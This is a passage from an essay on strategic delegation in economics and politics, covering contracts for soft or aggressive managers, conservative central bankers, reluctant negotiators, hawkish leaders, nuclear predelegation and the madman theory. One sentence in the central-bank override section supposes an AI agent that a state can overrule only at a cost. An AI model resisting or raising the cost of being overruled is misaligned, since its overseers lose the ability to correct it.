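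Without delegation, firms compete harder when they choose prices than when they choose quantities. If firm 1 raises its price by 1 while firm 2 holds its price fixed, firm 1 loses 2 units of sales. If firm 2 holds its output fixed instead, firm 2's price rises as demand shifts to it, and firm 1 loses only 1.5 units. An owner who controls how strongly the manager reacts to the rival can offset this difference. In the example, the best weight on the rival's profit is +1/3 when managers choose prices, which makes them softer, and −1/5 when they choose quantities, which makes them more aggressive. Both lead to a price of 50.

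The table gives the price and the profit per firm in the same market under each arrangement.

| Managers care about | They choose prices | They choose quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Price 46.67, profit 1,422 | Price 52.00, profit 1,536 |
| Profit and sales | Price 49.09, profit 1,481 | Price 49.47, profit 1,489 |
| Own profit and the rival's | Price 50.00, profit 1,500 | Price 50.00, profit 1,500 |

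Even the cruder sales contracts remove most of the gap. So the way firms compete still determines whether owners want softer or more aggressive managers, and whether delegation helps or hurts the firms, but it matters much less for the price customers pay.

Miller and Pazgal extended the result beyond linear demand, provided owners can induce the same behaviour from managers in either kind of competition. They also found that, with linear demand, an owner's best contract depends on whether the rival's manager chooses a price or a quantity, not on which one the owner's own manager chooses. Once the rival's choice is given, a manager is choosing a point on the remaining demand curve, and he can reach the same point by setting either the price or the quantity.

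### A way to collude without an agreement

A manager who gains when the rival's profit rises has a reason to compete less aggressively. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, argue that antitrust authorities should pay attention to such contracts. Under price competition, these contracts have the same effect as partial collusion, or as each firm owning part of the other, yet each owner can write one without talking to the rival. Shareholders with stakes in both firms would have their own reason to like soft managers.

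Firms can also collude without contracts, by threatening a permanent return to ordinary competition if anyone undercuts. Delbono and Lambertini calculated how much firms must care about the future for that threat to support the same profits as the contracts. In the running example, a firm that undercuts a price of 50 gains 12.5 once and then loses 78 in every later period, so the threat deters undercutting if firms value the next period's profit at only 14 per cent or more of this period's. Patient firms therefore hardly need the contracts and could aim for the full cartel price of 60. The contracts matter more for firms that are impatient or distrust each other, though contracts that respond to one another could in principle support any outcome that is efficient for the owners, including the cartel price.

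Relative-profit contracts are also more worrying than contracts based on sales. If two products are identical, price competition drives profits to zero even when contracts penalise sales, but Delbono and Lambertini point out that relative-profit contracts keep profits positive. In the earlier market for identical goods, each firm would earn 938, the same as it earns with these contracts when firms compete on quantity.

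Disclosure rules for large corporations make these contracts easier for a regulator to find. Delbono and Lambertini suggest that regulators look for contracts that put a positive weight on rivals' profits, and for firms in price-setting industries that leave capacity idle or dismantle it.

### Predicting the direction from outside

The fact that firms post prices does not show that soft managers are best. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, analysed firms that first choose how much to produce, then see each other's choices and compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the result is the same as under competition on quantity. Hotels, for example, change their room rates daily, but the case for aggressive managers may still apply if the decision that matters is how many rooms to have.

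The shape of demand matters too. Bulow and his co-authors stressed that firms' choices can be strategic complements or strategic substitutes whether the firms compete on price or on quantity. For instance, quantities can be strategic complements if a 1 per cent price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage. With two equal firms, that percentage must be below 1. An owner in such a market would want a soft manager even though the firms compete on quantity.

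It is also hard to tell from firms' behavior whether they compete on price or on quantity. Suppose a strike raises firm 2's costs. In the example, firm 1 will sell more at a higher price in both cases. For each 1 that its price rises, it sells 2 more units if the firms compete on price and 1.5 more if they compete on quantity. An analyst would need good estimates of demand to tell the two cases apart.

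The case for a soft manager also depends on whether the rival is already in the market. Bulow and colleagues noted that earlier work on potential entrants looked at their total profits, and so always favoured building excess capacity to deter them. Established rivals respond to marginal profitability instead. A soft manager helps against an established rival but also makes the market more attractive to a newcomer. If firm 2 in the example had not yet entered and entry cost 1,450, it would stay out against an ordinary manager, because it would earn only 1,422 before that cost. It would enter against a soft manager, because it would earn 1,473.

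## The case for central bankers and negotiators who differ from those they serve

Governments also delegate, and the people who respond to their delegates need not be competitors. When a government appoints a central banker, workers and employers take the appointment into account as they agree wages for the coming year, because their guess about how fast prices will rise depends on who controls monetary policy. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

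### Why governments get inflation they don't want

In a simple version of Rogoff's model, society's loss each year is

L = π² + (n − k)²,

where π is inflation and n is employment, in per cent above its normal level. Society would like employment to be k per cent above normal, because distortions in the labour market keep it too low. Employment depends on surprises:

n = π − πᵉ − s.

Here πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and s is a shock that averages zero, such as a jump in the oil price. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper, so firms hire more.

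Let k be 2, and suppose there is no shock. If people expected no inflation, a banker with society's goals would choose inflation of 1 per cent, which cuts the loss from 4 to 2. But people can work this out, so they expect some inflation. The banker's best choice is (πᵉ + 2)/2, and the only expectation that comes true is 2 per cent. Society then has 2 per cent inflation every year, no extra employment and a loss of 8. Economists call this inflation bias. A promise of zero inflation would fail for the same reason as the parent's threat to cancel the holiday.

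### A banker who is stricter than society

Suppose the government appoints a banker who minimises wπ² + (n − k)², where w is the weight on inflation and society's own w is 1. Solving as before gives

π = k/w + s/(1 + w) and n = −ws/(1 + w).

Average inflation is k/w, so a stricter banker lowers it. But that banker also does less to protect jobs. When w is 1, employment absorbs half of any shock, and when w is 3 it absorbs three quarters. If the shocks have variance σ², society's expected loss is

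k² + k²/w² + σ²(1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

The second term is the loss from inflation bias and the third is the loss from shocks. At w = 1 the banker responds to shocks exactly as society wants, so a slightly stricter banker barely increases the loss from shocks but noticeably lowers average inflation. The best w is therefore above 1. However, a banker who cares only about inflation is too strict. A slightly less strict banker would save many jobs after a bad shock and add only a little average inflation, which does almost no harm because the loss depends on its square. Rogoff found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

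Suppose nine years in ten bring no shock, and the tenth brings a shock of 8 that is equally likely to be good or bad. The best w is then about 2.6, which gives society an expected loss of 8.4, compared with 11.2 under a banker who shares its goals and 10.4 under one who cares only about inflation.

In the quantity model, the rival's owner could respond by hiring an aggressive manager, and both firms ended up poorer. Here nobody counters with a delegate of their own, so society keeps the gain. It still faces the ordinary agency problem that the delegate handles shocks differently from how society would like.

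### An override that costs something

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann added to Rogoff's model a government that can overrule the banker at a cost. If overruling is free, the government will do it whenever it disagrees, so people will expect the same inflation as if it had never appointed a banker. If overruling is impossible, Rogoff's trade-off remains.

If overruling the banker who cares only about inflation adds 2.25 to the government's loss, the government will do so only when it gains more than that from changing the inflation rate. Its gain is 2(π − g)², where π is the rate the banker sets and g is the rate the government would choose itself, so it will tolerate any rate within about 1.06 points of g. In an ordinary year g is 1.05 per cent, and the banker's choice of zero is just within that range. After a bad shock g is 5.05 per cent, and the banker sets 4 per cent to keep the government from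 imposing 5.05. The government never overrules the banker, but the possibility that it could makes the banker allow more inflation in a crisis.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's goals, or any banker the government can overrule for free | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| The best stricter banker, with no override (w = 2.6) | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation, with no override | 0 | 10.4 |
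| The same banker, with an override that costs 2.25 | 0.1 | 7.6 |

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, give real examples of such provisions. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert object that Lohmann's result requires a government to choose precisely both the banker's preferences and the loss it would suffer from an override. The public must also believe that the government would intervene in a crisis and not otherwise, although nobody can say exactly what counts as extreme.

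The objection about precision is weak in the example, because any override cost between 1 and 5 keeps the loss at or below 7.9. The objection about belief is harder to answer. A government that can call an ordinary slowdown extreme has, in effect, a low override cost. The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent that a state can overrule only at a cost.

Mihov and Sibert instead propose a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and whose true attitudes to inflation are unknown to the public. New members who would like to inflate have a reason to vote for low inflation at first, because a reputation for toughness makes a later inflation surprise more effective. When a shock is large enough, they vote for higher inflation. The committee therefore keeps inflation low in normal times but can still respond to a crisis, without any threat from the government.

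A government could also keep the banker's weights the same and change the target. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that, if employment shocks do not persist, a target below the inflation rate society wants does better than Rogoff's banker. In the example, the target would be −2 per cent. Average inflation would be zero, the banker would respond to shocks as society would like, and the loss would be 7.2, the lowest that any policy could achieve. But somebody has to hold the banker to this target, and if that is the government, its promise to do so must itself be credible. Mihov and Sibert say that actual examples are hard to find. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, add that a stricter banker can still help alongside such targets if people learn something about the coming shock before they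 agree wages, because the inflation bias then varies from year to year.

### What the record of independent central banks supports

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) found that industrialised countries whose laws made the central bank more independent had lower inflation. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found no sign that greater independence came with slower growth.

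The link between legal independence and low inflation is weaker support for Rogoff than it looks. Countries whose people dislike inflation may both keep it low and give their central banks independence, in which case the law is not the cause. In one study that also included poorer countries, the link disappeared. The law may be a poor guide to practice, since in a similar sample, countries that replaced their central bank governors more often did have higher inflation. Most indices of independence also score a bank partly by how much priority the law gives to fighting inflation over other goals, so they mix Rogoff's strictness with freedom from interference, though a bank can have either without the other.

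Debelle and Fischer also looked for the harm to output that Rogoff predicted. Output losses in recessions were larger in countries with more independent central banks. In the early 1980s Germany, whose central bank had a formidable reputation, lost output equal to about 3.6 per cent of GDP for each percentage point reduction in inflation, while the United States lost 1.8 per cent. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent. Rogoff's model also implies that, among countries with similar shocks, those with steadier inflation should have more variable growth, but Debelle and Fischer did not find this pattern. If anything, countries with steadier inflation had steadier growth, though that relationship was not statistically significant without Greece. They suspected that this was because some countries had larger shocks and less capable policymakers.

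Central bank independence may not last, either. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) describe it as widely successful but under threat in recent years. A strict banker does less to lower expected inflation if the government may soon replace them.

### Negotiators who want the agreement less

A country that sends a negotiator abroad does face an opponent with a delegate of its own, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, modelled two countries that negotiate over a good they share, such as lower carbon emissions. Each has one unit of resources. It spends a share x on cutting emissions, which helps both countries, and the rest on something only it enjoys, such as health care. A citizen of country 1 has the payoff

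θ ln(1 − x₁) + x₁ + x₂,

where θ is the citizen's taste for the private good. Left alone, this citizen would choose x₁ = 1 − θ.

If the decisive voter in each country has a θ of 0.2, each country spends 80 per cent on emissions without a treaty, and each voter's payoff is 1.278. If these voters negotiate in person, they agree on 90 per cent and each gets 1.340. Segendorff assumes that negotiators reach the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if talks failed.

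Now suppose that voter 1 elects a politician with a θ of 0.5, who will also set the country's policy if the talks fail. In that case he would spend only 50 per cent on emissions, which would leave voter 2 with 0.978, so voter 2 has much more to fear from failure than before. By Segendorff's formulas, country 1 agrees to spend 69 per cent and country 2 agrees to spend 92 per cent.

| | Voter 2 negotiates in person | Voter 2 elects a politician with θ = 0.5 |
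|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 negotiates in person | 1.340 each | Voter 1 gets 1.099, voter 2 gets 1.380 |
| Voter 1 elects a politician with θ = 0.5 | Voter 1 gets 1.380, voter 2 gets 1.099 | 1.223 each |

Each voter does better by electing the reluctant politician, whatever the other does. When both do so, each country spends 75 per cent, less than it would have spent without a treaty, and both voters are worse off than they would have been without the talks.

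Much of this harm comes from the politicians' power to act after a breakdown. If the voters take the decision back when talks fail, they elect politicians with a θ of only 0.28 and get 1.327 each, which is more than they get with no treaty but less than they get by negotiating in person. But in Segendorff's second essay, voters who can choose how much of this power to delegate hand over all of it. Both would benefit from a rule that limited it, but neither will impose the limit alone.

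### Environmental treaties

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) found in *International environmental agreements and strategic voting* that when pollution is fully global, voters elect politicians who pay no attention to the environment, and the treaty these politicians sign achieves nothing. If governments cannot negotiate, the elected politicians can be greener, the damage lower and the median voter better off.

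Arvaniti and Habla (2021), in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, show that the extreme version depends on the assumed costs. In their model, each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. Governments still send delegates who care less about the climate than they do, but two similar countries don't send delegates who care nothing about it, and total emissions are lower than without cooperation. The governments may not both gain, however, because a shared carbon market involves payments between countries, and each side picks a delegate who cares even less about the climate to improve its share. They estimate that a carbon market between any two of China, the European Union and the United States would leave one of them worse off than no cooperation, while a treaty with fixed national limits would benefit both.

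Some delegates may be greener than the people who choose them. Altamirano Cabrera (2008) considered two unequal countries that cannot pay each other, and found that one electorate chooses a greener government than its median voter would like and the other a less green one. Their treaty still cuts pollution. Arvaniti and Habla also report Hattori's finding that when countries set environmental policy without a treaty, voters choose less green politicians if the policies are strategic substitutes and greener ones if they are strategic complements. This matches the difference between quantity and price competition.

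In a model with several countries, Spycher and Winkler found that delegates who decide both whether to join a treaty and how much to emit can achieve the best outcome for the people who appointed them. But in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, Spycher (2026) finds that voters' strategic motives favour governments with little interest in the climate. These results are theoretical, and a country may elect such a government simply because its voters agree with it.

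### How voting rules change the best delegate

Two-sided talks need both sides' consent, but many political bodies decide by majority. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) models districts whose representatives vote on a public project and on payments between districts. A reluctant representative can demand more compensation for voting yes, but an enthusiastic one is cheaper to win over and so more likely to be part of the majority. Being in the majority matters because it can tax everyone else.

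If a project needs nearly everyone's consent, the majority has few districts left to tax and shares the proceeds among many members. Being in the majority is then worth little, so districts send reluctant representatives, as Schelling's argument suggests. If a project needs only a small majority, many districts are left out and being one of them is expensive, which can make enthusiasts the better choice. Harstad thinks this may help explain why the Council of the European Union, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for blocking proposals that the European Parliament would pass.

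Delegation can therefore change which voting rule is best. If the districts voted directly, unanimity would approve a project exactly when its total benefits exceeded its costs. Once they can choose their representatives strategically, unanimity blocks too many good projects, and Harstad finds that requiring a smaller majority works better.

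## The case for hawks and feigned madness in international crises

Governments that hold out in a military crisis may end up at war, whereas Harstad's reluctant representatives, who hold out for more money, at worst cause a good project to fail. Game theorists often study such crises with the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

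Suppose two states claim the same island, and each can stand firm or yield. If both yield, they share it.

| | State 2 yields | State 2 stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 yields | 5 each | State 1 gets 0, state 2 gets 10 |
| State 1 stands firm | State 1 gets 10, state 2 gets 0 | −100 each |

A state does best to stand firm if it expects its rival to yield, and to yield if it expects its rival to stand firm. It is therefore an equilibrium for either state to take the island while the other yields.

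### Sending a hawk

A hawkish delegate minds conflict less, or values winning more, than the principal does. Suppose state 1 hands the decision to a general who would rather fight than back down. He rates yielding to a firm rival at −200 but otherwise shares his government's payoffs, so he stands firm whatever state 2 does. If state 2 knows this, it yields, because yielding gives it 0 and standing firm gives it −100. State 1 then gets 10 without a fight.

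A mildly hawkish general would not have this effect. If he rated war at −50 and yielding at 0, he would still yield to a rival he expected to stand firm.

In the quantity game, each owner wanted an aggressive manager whatever the other owner did. In a crisis, a state's best response to a known hawk is to appoint a cautious delegate, because each state loses 100 if both appoint hawks. The advantage goes to the state that appoints its hawk first and makes sure the other side notices.

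The danger arises when each government must choose between a hawk and a cautious envoy who will yield, and neither learns of the other's choice in time to change its own. If h is the chance that the rival has sent a hawk, sending a hawk brings 10(1 − h) − 100h on average, and sending the envoy brings 5(1 − h). The hawk is better only if h is below 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent, because a hawk gains 5 more than the envoy would against a cautious rival but loses 100 more against another hawk. If each side lost 1,000 in a war instead of 100, h would have to be below 1 in 201.

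Chicken also assumes that a frightened rival backs down, but in some crises it attacks first. Suppose both states get 5 if they keep the peace and −10 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets −20. Neither state wants to attack a peaceful neighbour. But if state 1 appoints a general known to favour attacking, state 2 will attack as well, because −10 is better than −20. State 1 would have done better with a visibly peaceful commander, for the same reason that a firm competing on price does better with a soft manager.

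### How hawkish a leader citizens should want

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli ask what kind of leader would serve a country best when it can bargain with its rival. They define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does. A dictator who keeps most of the plunder has a bias above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

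In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser, so each country's expected wealth after a war is 90. A leader with bias B values the even chance of taking 40 at 20B. His expected loss is 30, with 10 from the cost of war and 20 from the even chance of losing 40. He therefore wants war if his bias is above 1.5.

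The other country can pay him to keep the peace. If its own leader is unbiased, it will pay up to 10, which is what it would expect to lose by fighting. The least that the biased leader will accept is

t = 20 − 30/B.

A leader with a bias of 2 accepts 5, and with a bias of 3 he needs the full 10. If his bias is above 3, he demands more than the other country would lose in a war, so the two countries fight.

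| | Country 2's leader has a bias of 1 | Country 2's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's leader has a bias of 1 | 100 each | Country 1 has 90, country 2 has 110 |
| Country 1's leader has a bias of 3 | Country 1 has 110, country 2 has 90 | War, 90 each on average |

Jackson and Morelli compare the choice of leaders to a game of Chicken, though with much milder stakes. They prove that there is always an equilibrium without war, in which at least one country chooses a hawkish leader, with a bias above 1. If one country chooses first, it becomes a Stackelberg leader and picks the highest bias that still lets the two sides avoid war. If the countries cannot pay each other, citizens want an unbiased leader, because a hawk's threats cannot win them anything.

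So far the citizens have known exactly how much a war would bring. Suppose instead that the winner may take either 40 or 60, and that country 1 must choose its leader before it knows which. A leader with a bias of 3 will win a payment of 10 if the prize is 40 but will start a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 avoids war in both cases, winning 5 if the prize is 40 and 10 if it is 60. If the larger prize has a 10 per cent chance, the more hawkish leader brings an average gain of 8 and the safer one brings 5.5. Citizens who judge war only by their country's actual gains and losses would thus choose a leader who starts one a tenth of the time. They would prefer the safer leader only if the larger prize had more than a 20 per cent chance.

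*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. A country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

By contrast, two unbiased leaders never fight in Jackson and Morelli's model if they can pay each other and keep their promises. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may help explain why democracies rarely fight one another, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

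A promise not to attack matters because a payment can make the recipient stronger. In another of their examples, a leader with a bias of 4 faces an unbiased country that would pay 10 to avoid war. If receiving 10 raised his chance of winning from a half to three quarters, he would take the money and attack anyway. A payment of 8 that barely changed the odds would keep the peace.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

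A leader can also make a threat believable without appointing anyone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties her hands by creating a penalty that she will suffer only if she backs down, such as voters' anger at a broken promise. She sinks costs by spending resources in advance that she cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops.

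In the island game, suppose the leader swears on television never to give way and would lose 150 by breaking her word. She will now fight a firm rival, because war would bring her −100 and yielding −150. A rival who has seen the broadcast therefore yields. If she instead spends 3 on moving troops, every outcome becomes 3 worse for her, so she would still rather yield than fight. The spending can help only by informing a rival who doesn't know how much she cares about the island, and who may conclude that a leader who cared little would have saved the money.

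Appointing a hawk works like tying hands, except that the principal chooses someone who already hates backing down. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. In Jackson and Morelli's model, citizens accept a similar risk when they choose the more hawkish leader.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds of signal, including costs that a state incurs in instalments. In his experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high.

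### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

In 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies if an attack left no time to reach the president. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept similar arrangements.

Eisenhower wanted to make sure that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. He did not pick these officers for being more warlike than he was. The arrangement is closer to Schelling's house buyer, whose agent has instructions that nobody can change in time, than to his thugs and sadists. It could also have worked as a commitment, because an enemy who knew about it would have had less to gain from a surprise attack.

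Secrecy weakened that effect. The government did not reveal the arrangements for decades, although Soviet planners may have suspected them. In the 1964 election, Johnson's campaign attacked Barry Goldwater for wanting to give commanders more say over battlefield nuclear weapons, even though Johnson's own commanders already had secret authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies. Announcing the policy might have deterred the Soviet Union more, but it would also have frightened voters and allies.

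Each extra person with authority to use nuclear weapons made an accident or a misjudgement more likely, whether or not the enemy knew of the delegation. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the US government, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the American commander in the Pacific had passed this authority to officers below him.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how dangerous a delegate can be when the other side doesn't know what weapons he has. Soviet forces on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, but American officials considering an invasion did not know the warheads had arrived. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev, at first had permission to use them against an invasion. During the crisis Moscow told him not to use them without its approval. Whatever authority he had could not deter an American government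 that didn't know about his warheads. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, learned of them only at a conference in Havana 30 years later.

### From Ellsberg's lecture to Nixon

Ellsberg had earlier helped start a different line of thought about nuclear threats. His 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness* argued that a leader who seems irrational can credibly make threats that nobody would believe from a sensible person. Schelling developed the idea in the 1960s. According to a commentary published by Tufts University, neither of them advised American presidents to act this way or thought it would work well in the long run.

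Richard Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman recalled that Nixon told him in 1968 about his "Madman Theory", which gave the idea its name. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, so his staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button.

In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and sent armed bombers towards the Soviet Union. He hoped that Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to settle. Latham (2026) judges that the alert had only a limited effect, and the Tufts commentary reports that Nixon's attempts won no concessions.

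Nixon's plan imitated delegation, but it involved no second person with different goals. His aides were to present Nixon himself as a dangerous commander beyond their control. If the Soviet Union ignored the alert, the next decision would fall to a president who did not want a nuclear war, whereas a real hawk would still want to stand firm.

The political scientist Frank Zagare raises a related objection in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. He argues that theories of deterrence based on the game of Chicken assume that leaders are rational when a threat deters them and irrational when they make one. Delegation partly avoids this contradiction, because a rational government can appoint a general who is also rational but has different preferences. The madman theory, by contrast, requires one leader to be reckless enough to frighten a rival and sensible enough to stop when the rival gives in.

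### Leaders with reputations for madness

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test of the theory. McManus used news reports to measure how often people described each leader as mad, and divided leaders into those with a strong reputation for madness, a slight one or none. She then tested whether other states were less likely to challenge the supposed madmen, and more likely to give in when one challenged them. The figures here come from her 2020 correction, which fixed a mistake in her measure of military power.

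The test of deterrence used 62,384 observations of pairs of states. In 0.7 per cent of them, one state started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to be the target. The estimates imply that a strong reputation raises a state's risk of facing such a dispute from 0.7 per cent to about 6 per cent, and a slight one raises it to about 1.1 per cent.

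McManus tested crisis bargaining on 759 disputes, in 42 per cent of which the target responded with military action. Contrary to the madman theory, targets were more likely to respond this way to leaders with a strong reputation for madness. Her estimates imply that a target with a 42 per cent chance of responding to an ordinary leader would have about a 59 per cent chance of responding to one with such a reputation. A slight reputation for madness made no clear difference overall, but it helped leaders who held less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military power.

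When another state challenged them, the supposed madmen had about a 22 per cent chance of responding, compared with 42 per cent for an ordinary leader. Other states may therefore have had good reason to doubt that these leaders would act at all.

The finding about deterrence is the firmer of the two. It held when McManus dropped quotations from the news reports, used only sources from outside the United States, or compared leaders in otherwise similar situations. It may still overstate the harm, since journalists are more likely to call a leader mad when he is already heading for a confrontation. She tried to correct for this by using the leader's reputation from the previous year and controlling for disputes he had recently started.

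The finding about crises rests on much less evidence. Leaders with a strong reputation started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years.

### Why a rival may refuse to yield to a madman

McManus's explanation is that a madman cannot credibly promise peace. A threat works only if the rival expects to be safer after giving in. In the island game, state 2 yields to the hawk because it expects to lose only the island. Suppose instead that it fears a second crisis, in which its weaker position would raise the cost of war from 100 to 150. If it thinks yielding now makes this later war more than two-thirds likely, it does better to fight now. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion* (2025).

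Some of McManus's evidence fits this explanation. A reputation for madness hurt a leader more in a crisis when his state was more powerful, as expected if rivals feared what he might do next. But power did not have the same effect on deterrence, where the reputation was harmful in any case. In a later talk with the same title at CEIBS, a business school in China, McManus described survey experiments that bear on the explanation more directly. Perceived madness made a leader's threats more credible and his promises of peace less credible, especially when his reputation was very strong.

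According to the Tufts commentary, McManus found that leaders gain more from a reputation for extreme preferences than for extreme tactics, and more from seeming mad about one issue than from seeming mad in general. Rivals can trust a leader who cares wildly about one island to stop once he has it. He closely resembles the general in the island game, who weighs the consequences as carefully as anyone but hates giving way on this one issue. The evidence against madmen in general therefore counts less against a hawk with a narrow mandate.

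### Costs at home

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found more support for the madman theory than most earlier researchers had. In five survey experiments, he found that perceived madness gives a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but significantly harms the leader at home. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, so the results are better evidence of how the public sees such leaders than of what a government would concede in a crisis.

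In 2025 Schwartz applied his findings to President Trump's tariffs in *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, an article for Responsible Statecraft. He argued that voters want competent leaders, so a leader who seems mad loses support, and foreign governments then doubt that he can keep up his threats. Trump had told his trade negotiator in 2017 to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In 2025 the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers in return for relief from his tariffs. But after a hostile reaction at home, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before making any deals. He later cut tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent without yet receiving any specific concession.

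Caitlin Talmadge and Samuel Seitz, writing for the MIT Center for International Studies in November 2025, were more sceptical. They noted that leaders as different as Nikita Khrushchev and Muammar Gaddafi had tried feigning madness, mostly without success. In *Do madman tactics work?*, Seitz attributed such failures to problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance. A rival may misread erratic behaviour, doubt that it is real, or doubt that giving in will bring safety.

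James Boys is less dismissive in *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026). He argues that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, though at enormous risk. In August 2026 he wrote in the Washington Examiner that Trump does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. Acting openly avoids the problem of an alert that nobody notices, but it also makes the behaviour look more like a tactic, which gives rivals a reason to call the bluff.

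Trump's threats against Iran in the spring of 2026 brought him little at first. All Rise News reported that after weeks of escalating threats, the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire that left Iran in control of the Strait of Hormuz. Trump called Iran's ten-point plan a workable basis for talks, although Iran had made the same demands well before his latest ultimatum. Iran did not respond as the state that yields in a game of Chicken would, but one crisis cannot show what a calmer president would have achieved.

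### Hawks as peacemakers

A hawk may have an advantage when the time comes to settle. Americans often say that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a well-known anti-communist of being soft. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a series of survey experiments with American respondents. They found that hawkish presidents had an advantage at home when they made peaceful gestures to an enemy, whether the attempt at peace succeeded or failed. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they saw a hawk who did so as a moderate.

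A settlement also needs the other side's trust, which a hawk seems less able to win. In a 2021 experiment, 2,186 Americans read about a future Russian leader who closed one of his country's seven Arctic bases. About 46 per cent thought the United States should close bases too if he had a reputation as a dove, compared with about 30 per cent if he had a reputation as a hawk. People were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. Closing five bases instead of one did not significantly narrow the gap in support. In a parallel experiment, Russia was the stronger power in the Arctic even after closing one base, and few people wanted to respond in kind to either leader.

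A government might therefore want a hawk to make its threats and a dove to negotiate afterwards. But a rival that expects the dove to take over soon has a reason to wait instead of yielding to the hawk.

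## The case for delegates who know less or can do less

A hawkish delegate stands firm because he would rather fight than yield. A delegate who cannot yield, or who never learns of a threat, may serve his principal just as well, even if the two want exactly the same things. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "weakness is often strength" because the freedom to choose includes the freedom to give in.

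### Out of reach or without authority

A threat can work only if it reaches its target. Schelling noted that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot communicate with the victim's friends or relatives. He suggested a law that would confine all of them as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admitted this might be impractical.

Being out of reach can also help someone who is making an offer. Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain by post, and a signed offer is final. If the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller signs one for $19,000, their letters cross and there is no sale. But if the seller knows that the buyer is at sea and cannot receive letters, she knows that she can prevent a stalemate only by holding back from signing her own offer.

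Other delegates hear the threat but have no power to give in. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so a robber gains nothing by threatening him. Time locks on bank vaults protect bank staff in the same way. A rule at Yale protected instructors from pressure by preventing them from changing recorded grades.

Negotiators can reduce their own authority. Before wage talks, union leaders may persuade their members that the company could pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would accept less. If the company then offers $1.60, the leaders can no longer prevent a strike.

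All these arrangements must be in place and visible before the other side commits itself. For example, the lock can't deter a robber who learns about it only after attacking the driver.

### Delegates who cannot hear excuses

A principal may want a delegate who cannot find out why an agent failed. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) showed that when information about an agent's performance is easier to get, the agent's incentives can weaken because threats are harder to commit to.

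For example, suppose a firm warns its suppliers that one late delivery will end the contract. Half of them are good suppliers, who always deliver on time if they make an effort and half the time if they don't. The rest are bad and always late. Renewal is worth 10 to a supplier, and the effort costs 3.

A purchasing manager who sees only the delivery dates will carry out the threat to drop late suppliers, since a late supplier is probably a bad one. Effort raises a good supplier's chance of renewal from a half to certainty, which is worth 5, so good suppliers make the effort. A manager who visits the factories and can tell good suppliers from bad ones will keep a good supplier who was late, because a replacement might be worse. Good suppliers know this and stop making the effort, so the better-informed manager gets more late deliveries. In practice, though, the manager who sees only the dates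 would also drop some good suppliers who had merely been unlucky.

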